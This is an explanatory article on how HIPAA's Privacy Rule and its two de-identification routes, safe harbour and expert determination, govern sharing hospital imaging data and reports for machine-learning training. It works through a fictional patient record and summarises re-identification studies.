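# Whether HIPAA's de-identification rules limit the distribution of health data used to train machine-learning models

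## When HIPAA applies to health data, and when it stops

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is a 1996 US federal law in which privacy was a minor part. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule*, Congress wanted, among other things, to make health insurance easier to get and keep and to reduce fraud in Medicare and Medicaid. It also added a subtitle called "Administrative Simplification" to move the health system to standard electronic transactions. The subtitle required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to write privacy standards if Congress did not pass its own by a deadline. Congress missed the deadline, so HHS wrote the Privacy Rule (45 CFR Part 164, Subpart E), which governs how health institutions use patients' information and to whom they may give it.

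HIPAA's Privacy Rule covers only information that identifies a patient or reasonably could. Once a hospital has removed the identifying details to the regulation's standard, the Rule no longer restricts how the remaining data is used or shared. Developers of machine-learning models depend heavily on this. A model can learn to detect pneumonia without patients' names, and developers want far more records than they could gather by asking each patient for written permission.

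A hypothetical hospital holds chest X-rays of 50,000 patients, 2,000 head CT scans, and radiologists' written reports on them. It wants to give the whole collection to one company to train a model, and later to post the same collection online for anyone to download.

### Who must follow the Privacy Rule, and for what

A **covered entity** is a health plan, a health-care clearinghouse (a firm that converts billing data from one format to another), or a provider that bills electronically. The hospital qualifies because it sends its claims to insurers by computer. A therapist who takes only cash and never sends an insurer an electronic claim may well not qualify. A company that sells sleep trackers directly to consumers doesn't qualify either, however sensitive the data it collects.

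A **business associate** is a contractor that handles patients' information on behalf of a covered entity. The cloud firm that stores the hospital's scans is a business associate even if its staff never open a file. The company that wants to train a model is a business associate if the hospital hires it to build a triage tool for the hospital's own emergency department. If it takes the scans to build its own product, it is working for itself, and signing a "business associate agreement" does not make it a business associate.

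**Protected health information** (PHI) is health information that identifies a person, or could reasonably be used to, and that a covered entity or its business associate holds. Health information includes a person's condition, the care they received and the payment for it. HHS's guidance, *Methods for De-identification of PHI* (2021), gives examples of what does and doesn't count as PHI. A hospital bill is PHI because it links a patient's name to treatment. A health plan's report that its members' average age is 45 is not, even though the plan calculated it from individual records. A name and telephone number in a public directory are not PHI, but the same details on a clinic's patient list are.

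An X-ray with the patient's name in the file is PHI. An X-ray without the name is also PHI if the file still includes the hospital's record number, since anyone with access to the records system could look the patient up.

An institution **uses** PHI when it works with the data internally and **discloses** PHI when it releases the data to anyone outside. A radiologist who opens last year's X-ray to compare it with today's is using PHI. The hospital discloses PHI when it sends that X-ray, with the patient's name attached, to the company. Training a model can involve either. If the hospital's own data scientists train one on identifiable scans, they are using PHI and need a basis in the Privacy Rule, even though the scans never leave the hospital.

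That basis is hard to find for the company's own product. The hospital could ask every patient for a signed authorisation. It could ask an institutional review board or a privacy board, committees that vet research, to waive that requirement for a research project. Or it could share a limited data set, which is PHI without direct identifiers but with dates and some geography. It may do so only for research, public health or its health-care operations, and only under a data use agreement, a contract that limits the recipient's use of the data. Under these options, the hospital could put the scans on a public website only if all 50,000 patients specifically agreed to that.

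### The Rule binds institutions and does not follow the data

HIPAA protects health data by imposing duties on certain holders of the data, not by attaching protection to the file itself. A patient who posts her own CT scan on a forum does not violate HIPAA, and neither does the forum. The form a patient signs to authorise a disclosure must include a warning that the recipient may pass the information on and that the Privacy Rule may then no longer protect it.

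Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that changes HHS published in November 2026 include a new formal definition of a "personal health application", an app that a consumer directs and that no covered entity or business associate manages. When a patient has her records sent to one, the Privacy Rule no longer covers them. Gayed (2026), in *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*, describes another provision that lets covered entities give PHI to social services agencies and community organisations to coordinate a person's care without that person's authorisation. Many of those bodies are not covered entities.

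Contracts extend HIPAA's reach somewhat. A business associate has direct duties under the Privacy Rule as well as those in its agreement, and it must impose the same limits on any subcontractor that handles the PHI. These obligations apply only to work done on the covered entity's behalf, and they end with the last contractor that holds PHI.

### Where data stop being PHI

Two provisions govern de-identification. The first, section 164.514(a), sets the standard. Its text is in eCFR's *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, part of a continuously updated online version of the Code of Federal Regulations that is not the official legal edition. The standard requires that the information not identify an individual, and that there be "no reasonable basis to believe" that anyone could use it to do so. Deleting the names from the X-rays meets the first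 condition at best. For example, a report that describes a 43-year-old firefighter's injuries in a named warehouse fire may contain no patient name, but a local reader would still know whose it was.

Under the second provision, section 164.502(d), information that meets the standard no longer counts as individually identifiable, and the requirements of the Privacy Rule do not apply to it. HHS says in its guidance that the Privacy Rule does not restrict the use or disclosure of de-identified information, whichever method an institution uses, because the information is no longer PHI. The guidance is HHS's interpretation of its own regulation, and a court could read the text differently. But HHS also enforces the Privacy Rule, and the wording of 164.502(d) leaves little room for another reading on this point.

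An institution may not decide for itself, by looking the data over, that they meet the standard. The next paragraph of the regulation, 164.514(b), allows that conclusion by two routes only:

- **Safe harbour.** The institution removes eighteen listed kinds of identifier and has no actual knowledge that what is left could identify someone.
- **Expert determination.** A person with suitable statistical and scientific knowledge finds, and documents, that the risk of identification is very small.

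*HHS Publishes Guidance on How to De-Identify Protected Health Information*, a summary by the law firm Hunton, describes the same two de-identification methods. A dataset whose owner calls it "scrubbed" or "pseudonymised" does not count as de-identified under HIPAA until someone can show which of the two methods the owner followed.

Section 164.502(d) attaches two conditions to the exemption. First, the hospital may label each patient's images with a study number and keep a private list matching numbers to patients, so that it can add follow-up scans later, but handing over the list, or any other means of working back from the number, is a disclosure of PHI. Second, if the hospital links de-identified records back to named patients, the records become PHI again in its hands, and it may use them only as the Privacy Rule permits. The Privacy Rule does not impose this second condition on a company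 that is neither a covered entity nor a business associate, so a hospital that wants such a company to promise not to re-identify anyone has to get that promise by contract.

### Making the data is itself a use of PHI

The Privacy Rule applies to the process of de-identifying data, though not to the de-identified data that result. Whoever removes the identifiers has to open files that still contain them, and HHS treats this as a use of PHI. Section 164.502(d) permits a covered entity, such as a hospital, to use PHI to create de-identified information, and the regulation's definition of "health care operations" lists the same activity, so the hospital needs no authorisation from its patients. Its ordinary duties to protect PHI continue until the work is done. For example, a data scientist who copies 50,000 named X-rays to a personal laptop to de-identify them at home has mishandled PHI, even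 if every identifier is then removed correctly.

Institutions more often go wrong with contractors. A hospital may give PHI to a business associate to de-identify, whether or not the hospital will use the output. But the business associate may use PHI only as its agreement allows. If the agreement does not cover de-identification, the business associate may not do it, even if the de-identified data seem harmless. In its sample contract language, HHS advises the parties to specify whether the business associate may de-identify PHI, and suggests that they also settle how it will do so and what it may do with the result.

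Suppose the cloud firm that stores the hospital's scans de-identifies them and sells the output as training data. If its agreement covers only storage and backup, the firm has used PHI without permission, even if the output meets the standard of 164.514. If the agreement allows de-identification and puts no limit on the output, the Privacy Rule does not stop the firm from using and selling the result for its own purposes. HHS gave essentially this answer when asked about health information organisations, which move records between providers. A hospital's lawyers should therefore look for a de-identification clause in every vendor contract, including contracts unrelated to research.

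The company that will train the model can get the data in two workable ways. The hospital can de-identify the collection first and give the company only the result, so the company never handles PHI. Or the hospital can appoint the company as its business associate, under an agreement that authorizes the de-identification, and let it keep the de-identified output. The second is often cheaper, since the company may have better tools, but it lets the company decide how much detail to remove when it has the strongest interest in keeping that detail.

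### De-identified does not mean anonymous

Health data are "de-identified" under HIPAA when they have met a legal standard by one of the two methods, which does not make them anonymous in the ordinary sense of being impossible to trace. HHS acknowledges that both methods, even when properly applied, leave some risk that a person could link the data back to a patient, writing that "although the risk is very small, it is not zero."

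A small risk per patient adds up over a large collection. If each patient had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of being identified, the expected number identified among 50,000 would be five. Being identified would not by itself give those five people a claim under the Privacy Rule if the hospital had followed its de-identification method correctly. So a hospital that tells patients or the press that the scans are "anonymous" is promising more protection than the law requires or the hospital can guarantee.

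### The November 2026 amendments

On 19 November 2026 HHS published a final rule amending the Privacy Rule. It grew out of HHS's January 2021 proposal, *Proposed Modifications to the HIPAA Privacy Rule*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, gives the effective date as 19 January 2027 in *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report it sent to Senate and House committees on 3 December. Institutions then have 180 days to comply. Gayed, who writes an investment newsletter, puts the compliance date at 19 July 2027, which fits that count. Pennic adds that institutions get longer to revise certain existing business associate agreements.

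Judging by published accounts, the changes do not concern de-identification. *Final HIPAA Privacy Rule affects dental practices' records access requirements* (2026), an American Dental Association news item reposted by Texas Dentists for Medicaid Reform, groups them under patients' access to their records, information sharing for care coordination, and administrative procedures. According to GAO, HHS's stated purposes were care coordination, individual engagement and lighter burdens.

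That is good evidence, but not proof, that the standard in 164.514(a) to (c) stands. Gayed reports that one of the changes limits how hard an institution may make it for patients to prove who they are, and the general duty to verify identity is in paragraph (h) of the same section. A notice that HHS has "amended 164.514" would therefore not show that the de-identification standard had changed. The amending text, which begins at 91 Fed. Reg. 74848, settles the question, and the hospital's lawyers should read it before relying on the old wording for a release after 19 January 2027. The existing text applies until that date.

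### What the hospital must settle, in order

1. Is the collection PHI in the hands of a covered entity? For this hospital it is, so the Privacy Rule applies until de-identification is complete.
2. Who will de-identify the files? If a contractor will, its agreement must allow it.
3. Which route will the hospital take, and what record will show that it followed it?
4. Do the image files hold identifiers outside the written reports, in their headers or in text that is part of the picture?
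5. Could someone recognise a patient from the anatomy itself, above all from a face rebuilt out of a head CT?
6. May the company pass the data on, and may the hospital post them openly?
7. Which contracts, state laws and other federal rules still restrict the data after HIPAA has dropped away?

The hospital should have the first five answers before it shares any file outside the hospital. It should ask the fifth question again before the public release, because it can choose one company and hold it to a contract, but it can't do either with everyone on the internet.

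## The safe-harbour route: removing the eighteen identifiers

A hospital that takes the safe-harbour route does not need a statistician. It works from a fixed list, which covers identifiers of the patient and also of the patient's relatives, employers and household members. HHS gives the eighteen in this order:

1. names
2. places smaller than a state, including street, city, county and ZIP code, apart from some three-digit ZIP prefixes
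3. dates tied to the person, except the year, and ages over 89
4. telephone numbers
5. fax numbers
6. email addresses
7. Social Security numbers
8. medical record numbers
9. health plan member numbers
10. account numbers
11. certificate and licence numbers
12. vehicle identifiers, including number plates
13. device identifiers and serial numbers
14. web addresses
15. IP addresses
16. biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints and voice prints
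17. full-face photographs and comparable images
18. any other number, characteristic or code that is unique to the person

The eighteenth item covers identifiers that the other seventeen miss. HHS's examples include a clinical-trial record number, a barcode that a records system assigns to each patient, and an occupation that only one person holds, such as president of the state university. Items 16 and 17 are harder to apply to the head CTs, because software can reconstruct a patient's face from a scan.

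### One record, before and after

Suppose one of the 50,000 patients is Margaret Ellison, a fictional example. The table combines her database entry with the radiologist's report on her X-ray.

| Line | Hospital's record | De-identified record |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Margaret Ellison | deleted |
| File name | ME_chest_4471902 | P-20817 |
| Born | 14 March 1931 | 1934 or earlier |
| Age at X-ray | 93 | 90 or older |
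| Address | 8 Quarry Lane, Canaan, Vermont 05903 | Vermont, 000 |
| Social Security number | ends in 6621 | deleted |
| Daughter's telephone | 802-555-0142 | deleted |
| X-ray taken | 2 June 2024 | 2024 |
| History | Ran the county's only bank. Pacemaker, serial no. PK88213. Cough since Easter. | Pacemaker. Cough. |
| Comparison | X-ray of 19 May 2024 | earlier X-ray, 2024 |
| Finding | Right lower lobe pneumonia | unchanged |
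| Read by | Dr Okafor | Dr Okafor |

The header inside the X-ray file repeats much of this and needs its own cleaning.

The hospital may keep Ellison's state. It may keep the first three digits of her ZIP code only if more than 20,000 people live in all the ZIP codes that begin with those digits combined. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. Her prefix, 059, is one of seventeen that HHS listed as too small, using the 2000 census. HHS still publishes the list but warns institutions not to rely on it where newer census figures exist, so the hospital has to redo the count even if its vendor's software has the seventeen prefixes built in.

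The hospital may keep only the year of any date directly related to the patient, which HHS says includes the date of a test. It must also remove the phrase "since Easter", which points to a specific date. It may state any age up to 89, but above that it must write "90 or older" and generalise any other detail that reveals the age. In HHS's example, the birth year of a patient born in 1910 and treated in 2010 is reported as "on or before 1920". By the same calculation, Ellison's birth year of 1931 becomes 1934 or earlier.

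Parts of an identifier must also be removed. HHS gives initials and the last four digits of a Social Security number as examples, so the old file name would have to go even if it didn't contain the record number. The reference to the bank must be removed under item 18, because the county's older residents would know who ran it.

### Study numbers and hashes

The study numbers that let the hospital add follow-up scans later must meet the conditions of section 164.514(c). The hospital must keep the lookup list private, must not derive the numbers from information about the patients, and must not use them for anything else. Random numbers are acceptable, but numbering patients in order of X-ray date is riskier because a low number then indicates an early date.

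Engineers often prefer to replace the record number with a hash, a fixed-length string produced by a formula that nobody can run backwards, because the hospital then has no list to guard. But a recipient can hash every possible record number and find the one that matches. Ellison's record number has seven digits, so an ordinary laptop can try all ten million possibilities in seconds. HHS therefore counts a code that comes from a hash without a secret key as an identifier.

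It is less clear whether safe harbour permits hashes made with a secret key. HHS faults the hash in its example for lacking a key, but it also says that under safe harbour a code derived from PHI generally has to be removed. HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), the dated edition of the same guidance, plainly accepts keyed hashes only in an answer about expert determination, and only if nobody discloses the key to the recipients. Under safe harbour, random numbers avoid this uncertainty because they are not derived from PHI.

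### Identifiers in written reports

Cleaning a database mostly means deleting columns. The radiologists' reports are harder, because an identifier can appear anywhere in a sentence. In both, HHS requires any listed identifier to be removed if it is recognisable as one. If a note says that the patient is executive vice president of the state university, that detail must be removed. An unexplained "Newark, NJ" in an intake note may stay, because it could be the patient's home, a previous clinic or the scene of a car accident. Sometimes nobody can tell what a string means, as with HHS's example of "5/97", which could be a date or a ratio.

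Clinicians' names may stay in the data. The rule requires removing identifiers of the patient and of the patient's relatives, employers and household members, and HHS confirms that it does not explicitly require removing the names of providers or staff. The hospital may still delete Dr Okafor's name, and should if it would help someone recognise a patient.

Reading 50,000 reports by hand is impractical, so software does most of the identifier removal, and its accuracy depends heavily on which notes it is used on. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), a model trained on one shared collection of clinical notes found only 39% of the names in a different set of nursing notes, in which older dictionary-based tools found 97%.

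In *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026) tested eight large language models and two purpose-built tools on 100 paediatric oncology notes from Texas Children's Hospital, in which trained annotators had marked 5,322 identifiers. Given a prompt that listed HIPAA's categories, the best model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.6, removed 96.0% of the identifiers. Stanford's TiDE removed 75.9%, though the researchers ran it without the list of each patient's known details that it normally uses. Dates made up 72% of the identifiers, so the overall scores mostly measure how well a system finds dates.

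Sonnet missed 211 identifiers in one representative run, and 61 of those were local shorthand such as "TCH" for the hospital or the name of a building. Naming these categories in the prompt reduced the 61 to 13. The annotators counted some items that HHS would let a hospital keep, such as staff names and pager numbers. The models also removed 414 items that the annotators had not marked, and an expert who reviewed 49 of them found that all 49 were identifiers under the study's definition.

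Published scores are therefore a poor guide to how a tool will perform on another hospital's reports. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of language-model de-identification, found that papers often report near-perfect results that are hard to reproduce. Software can also delete too much. In a physician review that *TIDE 2.0* (2026) cites, removing a phrase that software had wrongly flagged as an identifier usually changed the note's clinical meaning. *TIDE 2.0*, an open-source engine, replaces names with realistic false ones and keeps them consistent across a patient's notes. This also means that a reader can't tell a real name the software missed from the invented ones.

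The regulation sets no acceptable error rate. If the hospital releases a report with Ellison's name still in it, it has disclosed PHI, even if the software is accurate on average. The hospital should therefore have people read a random sample of its cleaned reports. If they read 300 and find no identifiers, the hospital can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleaned reports still contain one. Out of 50,000, that could still mean several hundred reports.

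### Actual knowledge

Removing the eighteen identifiers is not enough if the hospital knows that what remains would identify someone. HHS defines actual knowledge as "clear and direct knowledge" of this, and gives four examples of an institution that has it:

- **A revealing occupation.** The record lists the patient as a former president of the state university. Almost any further detail, such as age, settles who it is. The institution fails unless it made a good-faith effort to remove the occupation.
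- **A relative among the recipients.** The data are going to a researcher on the institution's own staff. The institution knows that the researcher's spouse or child is in the data, and that the sequence of operations would be enough for the researcher to recognise them.
- **A publicised event.** A patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, the press covered it, and the institution knew of the coverage. The firefighter hurt in a named warehouse fire is the same kind of case.
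- **A recipient with the means.** Someone has told the institution that the recipient holds a table or algorithm that can identify the patients.

The last example matters most for the hospital's plan. If the training company mentions that it can match X-rays to a customer file it already owns, the hospital can't use safe harbour for that company unless the hospital later learns that the company can't do this.

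According to HHS, knowing about studies in which researchers re-identified other people's data does not by itself amount to actual knowledge. HHS also does not expect an institution to presume that every possible recipient has those researchers' skills, because safe harbour is meant to stay a simple method. A hospital that knows about the studies described below can therefore still use safe harbour.

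HHS's guidance does not address a hospital that tries to re-identify patients in its own data. If staff ran a published method on reports with the identifiers removed and correctly named some patients, the hospital would have concluded that the remaining information can identify people, which is very close to HHS's definition of actual knowledge. The current rule gives a cautious institution a reason not to run such a test.

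### What a model loses

Safe harbour does little harm to a model that detects pneumonia from a single X-ray, because the finding stays in the record. It does much more harm to a model that predicts whether a patient will get worse. Ellison's two X-rays were taken a fortnight apart, but the de-identified record shows only that both date from 2024. Nobody training on it can tell whether her pneumonia lasted days or months, or whether she fell ill in flu season. X-rays taken on 30 December and 2 January also carry different years, so they appear further apart than two taken in January and November of the same year.

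It is unsettled whether the hospital may write "14 days after previous X-ray" instead. The regulation forbids elements of dates, and a count of days isn't obviously an element of any date. But HHS says that derivatives of listed identifiers aren't allowed either, and the count is derived from two dates. HHS doesn't mention intervals in its two answers about dates.

Intervals can also reveal the dates. Two X-rays that are both marked 2023 and 364 days apart must have been taken on 1 January and 31 December. A recipient who learns the date of one event, perhaps from a newspaper report of a car crash, can work out the dates of all the others. Some projects shift every date in a patient's record by the same random number of days, but this preserves the intervals and so raises the same question. A hospital whose model depends on timing would do better to have an expert assess the intervals than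 to rely on HHS's silence about them.

Safe harbour also removes most geographic detail, leaving at most the first three digits of a ZIP code. *A survey of automatic de-identification of longitudinal clinical narratives* (2018) notes that three-digit ZIP codes are too coarse for many social and public-health studies. A model trained on the hospital's collection could not learn, for instance, that patients from one part of town arrive sicker.

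### How often anyone has identified a patient

The early estimates counted the people who are unique on the facts that safe harbour leaves in the data. Benitez and Malin (2010), in *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule*, used 2000 census figures and assumed an attacker who knew the name, birth date, sex, race and county of everyone in a state. When the data included only year of birth, sex and race, 0.01% to 0.25% of a state's population were unique. For a limited data set, which keeps the full birth date and the county, the range was 10% to 60%. If the hospital's patients resembled their state's population, 5 to 125 of the 50,000 would be unique under safe harbour.

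That is a worst case, because real attackers don't have a complete register. When Benitez and Malin assumed that the attacker had only the voter lists each state sells, the figure dropped in many states and reached zero in some. The cost per person identified ranged from $0 to $17,000.

Kwok and Lafky then tried a real match in 2011, in a test that HHS sponsored. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, they compared 15,000 safe-harbour admission records from a regional hospital with a marketing file of 30,000 people. They found 20 apparent matches, of which 2 were correct, or 0.013% of the records. An attacker without the true identities to check against could not have known which two were correct.

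Both results depend on the attacker using demographic facts alone. *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data* (Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues, 2017) tested an attack that used other details as well. The data came from a study of household pollution in California. HIPAA did not cover the study, but the researchers redacted its data to the safe-harbour standard or beyond. One team held the participants' names while another tried to find them by comparing house details, such as the number of rooms and the year of construction, with a property-tax file that cost $35. In one neighbourhood the second team correctly named 8 of 32 participants. When the data gave birth years only in ranges of ten or twenty years, it named 1 of 32. The sample is tiny, and a chest X-ray record doesn't include house details. But the experiment shows that the risk depends on which other columns the hospital leaves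 in, most of which aren't on the list of eighteen identifiers.

News stories are another source of outside detail. *Risks to Patient Privacy* describes an earlier test in which Sweeney matched 35 of 81 people in news stories to hospital records that Washington State had released without meeting HIPAA's standard. In Maine, the same kind of attack matched 28.3% of names to the data as the state released them, but only 3.2% after the researchers redacted the data to safe harbour. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (2011) argues that an attack on badly de-identified data does not show how well proper de-identification works.

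The 2026 evidence concerns clinical notes, where an attacker has far more to go on. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, took 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and cleaned them with Philter, a widely used tool. They then simulated an attack:

1. They trained a language model on 80% of the patients to predict six facts from a cleaned note: sex, borough, year, month, local income and type of insurance.
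2. They ran it on notes from patients it had not seen.
3. They searched a database of patients for everyone who fitted the predictions.
4. They calculated the chance of picking the right patient at random from that group.

The chance of success is the probability that the group contains the right patient, divided by the size of the group. For example, if the right patient is in the group 10% of the time and the group has 30 people, the chance is about 0.33%. Jiang and colleagues reached at most 0.34%, about 37 times the best result from always guessing the most common answer (0.0091%). The model correctly identified the patient's sex more than 99.7% of the time.

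At the same rate, an attacker would name about 170 of the hospital's 50,000 patients correctly and 49,830 wrongly, and the method offers no way to tell which names are correct. Sweeney and colleagues would not find that reassuring, since in their view a person whom an attacker confidently misidentifies can suffer the same harm as one named correctly.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some ways. The model learned from the hospital's own labelled notes, and the database held every patient. Philter may also have left in details that safe harbour requires a hospital to remove, so the result reflects how a hospital might really clean its notes, and the figure for perfect compliance could be lower. In other ways the attack was weaker than it could have been. It used BERT, a small model released in 2018, and picked at random from the final group. Jiang and colleagues point out that an attacker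 could instead use a current AI agent to search the web and social media for the right person, though they did not test this.

To test how much a diagnosis alone reveals, they also asked the model to predict the patient's borough. On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, it scored 58.6 from the diagnosis alone, 78.4 from the de-identified note and 82.8 from the original. Removing the identifiers did little to hide where people lived. Knowing the borough does not identify the patient, but it narrows the search. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) lists other clues that survive in notes, including occupation, family relationships and medical history over time, and adds that de-identification tools work less well for some demographic groups than for others.

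### Whether the list is obsolete

*Not So Private* (Tovino, 2022) reviews cases in which researchers, journalists and companies could put names back on supposedly de-identified data, and proposes amendments that include a ban on re-identification and on discrimination using health data. Some of these cases, including the Washington State hospital records, bear only indirectly on safe harbour. In Stanford HAI's *De-Identifying Medical Patient Data Doesn’t Protect Our Privacy* (2021), the Stanford professor Nigam Shah complains that hospitals still practise de-identification "as interpreted in 1996" and then wonder why it fails, though the list of eighteen identifiers came later, with the Privacy Rule. Shah argues that researchers should be able to use full records under the same confidentiality as the patient's own doctors, and that hospitals should stop spending millions of dollars a year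 on removing identifiers.

Defenders reply that safe harbour was never meant to eliminate risk. Deven McGraw, then the HHS official in charge of health privacy, said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that faulting de-identification for not reaching zero risk "reflects a misunderstanding of the purpose". Barth-Jones (2020), in slides defending HIPAA de-identification, puts the risk under safe harbour at 4 in 10,000. According to the survey of clinical narratives, an institution that follows the list of identifiers also faces less legal risk because the law itself sets that list. Even Sweeney and colleagues call the method convenient, since a researcher can comply without special software or statistics.

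The defence is strong for tables but much weaker for written reports. An auditor can open the hospital's spreadsheet and quickly see that it has no column for names and no date finer than a year. Nobody can check 50,000 reports that way, and most of the details that identified patients in the New York notes were not among the eighteen identifiers. Barth-Jones's 4 in 10,000 is an estimate of how many people are unique on basic demographic facts, so it does not measure the risk from details in notes.

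This is a reason for the hospital to split the collection. It can put the database fields through safe harbour and give the company coded findings, such as "pneumonia, right lower lobe", instead of the reports. If the company needs the radiologists' own sentences to train a model to write reports, the hospital should have an expert assess them before it shares them.

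## The expert-determination route: showing that the risk is very small

A hospital that wants its released data to include the number of days between two X-rays, or the radiologists' own sentences, needs an expert to assess the risk. Section 164.514(b)(1) doesn't ban any detail outright. It allows a release if a qualified person determines and documents that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

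HHS sets no numerical threshold for "very small". How easily someone can identify a patient depends on who they are and what else they can look up, so HHS leaves the expert to fix an acceptable level for the particular data and recipient. Its guidance describes a common way of working, which is not compulsory:

1. The expert assesses how far the anticipated recipients could identify patients in the data as they stand.
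2. The expert advises the hospital on ways to alter the data.
3. The expert makes the alterations that the hospital's data managers accept.
4. The expert assesses the altered data. If the risk is still more than very small, the work goes back to step 2.
5. The expert documents the methods and results, which the hospital must show to HHS's Office for Civil Rights (OCR) on request.

### Who counts as an expert

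HHS does not require an expert to hold a specific degree or certificate. Statisticians, mathematicians and other scientists can qualify, and they may have learned the work through practice. If OCR investigated the hospital's release, it would review the expert's training, professional experience and record of de-identifying health data. The hospital's own biostatistician could serve as the expert, but only with experience de-identifying health data, and the hospital should document that experience before the work begins.

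John D. Cook's *HIPAA De-identification Expert*, a consulting statistician's page for prospective clients, describes a typical project. The expert starts with a description of the data fields, without the data, and finishes with a report of recommended procedures and a finding that the risk is low as long as the client follows them. This can work for a spreadsheet, but for the radiologists' reports the expert has to read a sample, because a column labelled "report text" would not show that one entry mentions the county's only bank.

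### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs three things to put a name to a record. The details in the record must fit few or no other people. Some source, such as a voter register, must list the same details next to names. The attacker also needs a way to match the two, usually columns that appear in both. HHS gives an example of four patients without names, each with a different combination of age, ZIP code and sex. An attacker can look up three of them in the voter register, but the fourth is 15 and too young to be in it.

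HHS also offers three tests of how much a detail could help identify a patient. Replicability is how reliably the detail stays the same for one person. Availability is whether another source links the detail to a name, and who can access that source. Distinguishability is how much the detail sets one patient apart from the others. The table applies these tests to Margaret Ellison, the fictional 93-year-old from Canaan, Vermont.

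| Detail | Replicability | Availability | Distinguishability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | never changes | voter lists, birth and marriage records | very high with sex and ZIP code |
| ZIP code | changes if she moves | voter lists | low alone |
| Pacemaker | lasting | family, neighbours, her doctors | low, since many people her age have one |
| Pneumonia in June 2024 | clears up | her insurer, and anyone she told | high in a small town |

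A detail carries the most re-identification risk when it is distinctive, stays the same over time, and is available to outsiders with a name attached. HHS notes that laboratory values can be highly distinctive and still carry little risk, because they change from test to test and few people outside health care see them with a name attached.

HHS cites national estimates that about 0.04% of US residents have a unique combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code. If the hospital's 50,000 patients were typical, that would be 20 people. Over 50% of residents have a unique combination of full birth date, sex and five-digit ZIP code, which would be more than 25,000 of the patients.

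The gap comes from the number of possible combinations. Ninety birth years and two sexes make 180 combinations, so a three-digit ZIP area of 100,000 people averages over 500 residents per combination. Full birth dates make about 65,700 combinations, so in a five-digit ZIP code of 10,000 people, most residents are the only person with theirs. The hospital's real figure is probably above 20, since people who need chest X-rays tend to be old and a 95-year-old shares a birth year with few other people. An expert would redo the count with census figures for the area the hospital serves.

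None of those 25,000 patients is identified yet. An attacker still has to find a source that lists their birth dates and ZIP codes with their names. Voter registers do this, but they leave out children, non-citizens and everyone who never registered. Their price also varies by state. HHS reports that the register is free in North Carolina and costs over $15,000 in Wisconsin, although that price would hardly deter a company with the budget to train a large model.

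A record can also be unique in the hospital's data but match several people in the wider population. HHS describes a dataset with one 25-year-old man from a region where five such men live. An expert who has no population figures for the region assumes that he is the only one and recommends removing his record. This errs on the side of privacy, but the dataset loses a record that could safely have been kept.

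### Groups of look-alikes

Experts often measure the risk with **k-anonymity**. They first pick out the details an attacker could plausibly know, such as age, sex and area, which they call quasi-identifiers. A dataset is k-anonymous if every record shares its quasi-identifiers with at least k − 1 other records. An attacker who knows that Ellison is in the data and knows all her quasi-identifiers will then find at least k records that fit her equally well. The chance of picking hers is at most 1/k, or about 9% when k = 11.

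HHS recommends no particular k, and 9% is not small in the ordinary sense. If all 50,000 patients were in groups of exactly 11, an attacker with a complete and accurate list of their names and quasi-identifiers could guess at every record and expect to get about 4,545 right, without knowing which ones. The argument for accepting such a figure is that hardly anyone has that list, so 1/k is an upper limit on the chance that a very well-informed attacker matches a record correctly.

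The reported risk depends on whether the expert uses the worst record or the average. Suppose 10 of 50,000 patients are unique and the rest are in groups of about 1,000 indistinguishable patients. The average chance of a correct match is only 0.12%, but for the 10 it is 100%. *The Costs of Anonymization* calls the maximum "prosecutor risk" and the average "marketer risk". HHS leans towards the maximum, since it expects the expert to look for the most vulnerable record. The 0.34% that Jiang and colleagues measured on the New York notes is an average, so the hospital can't compare it with a limit on the worst record's risk.

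k-anonymity also leaves a gap. If all 11 women in one group have lung cancer, a neighbour who knows that Ellison is among them learns her diagnosis without picking out her record. El Emam, Arbuckle and colleagues (2012), in *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data*, call this attribute disclosure, and hold that the Privacy Rule is concerned only with attaching a name to a record. An expert can therefore pass data that would still reveal something about a known patient. A hospital that cares about more than compliance should ask for a separate check.

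### Thresholds in use

Organisations that publish patient-level data use ceilings of 5% to 10% on the risk of re-identification. Health Canada's *Public Release of Clinical Information* encourages drug companies to keep the risk to 9%, which it equates with groups of 11, in the trial documents it posts online. The European Medicines Agency recommends the same ceiling, and *Re-identification potential of structured health data* explains that it applies to the most exposed person in the data. According to *A proposed de-identification framework for a cohort of children*, Ontario's privacy commissioner suggests a ceiling of 10% where the invasion of privacy would be low, 7.5% where it would be medium and 5% where it would be high, with groups of 10, 15 and 20 respectively.

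*Assessing Local Differential Privacy for Compliance with the Personal Data Protection Law* attributes to the Privacy Rule a risk ceiling of 0.33 for data shared with a trusted party and of 0.09 to below 0.05 for public release, but neither the regulation nor HHS's guidance contains those numbers.

The "rule of 11" that hospital analysts often quote comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which forbids researchers who use its data to publish any count below 11 (*Manuscripts & Publications*). That rule governs tables and text in publications, not files with a row for each patient. The Arkansas Department of Health's *Small Numbers Standards* (2025), which requires staff to suppress counts below ten, explicitly excludes record-level data. An expert may use 11 as a minimum group size but has to justify it for the particular release.

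### Altering the records

If the risk is too high, the expert changes the data. The table shows five techniques on Ellison's record.

| Technique | Hospital's record | Released record |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression | Ran the county's only bank | deleted |
| Generalisation | aged 93, Canaan, Vermont 05903 | aged 85 or over, Vermont |
| Perturbation | weight 61 kg | weight 63 kg |
| Date shifting, 17 days back | X-rays on 19 May and 2 June 2024 | X-rays on 2 May and 16 May 2024 |
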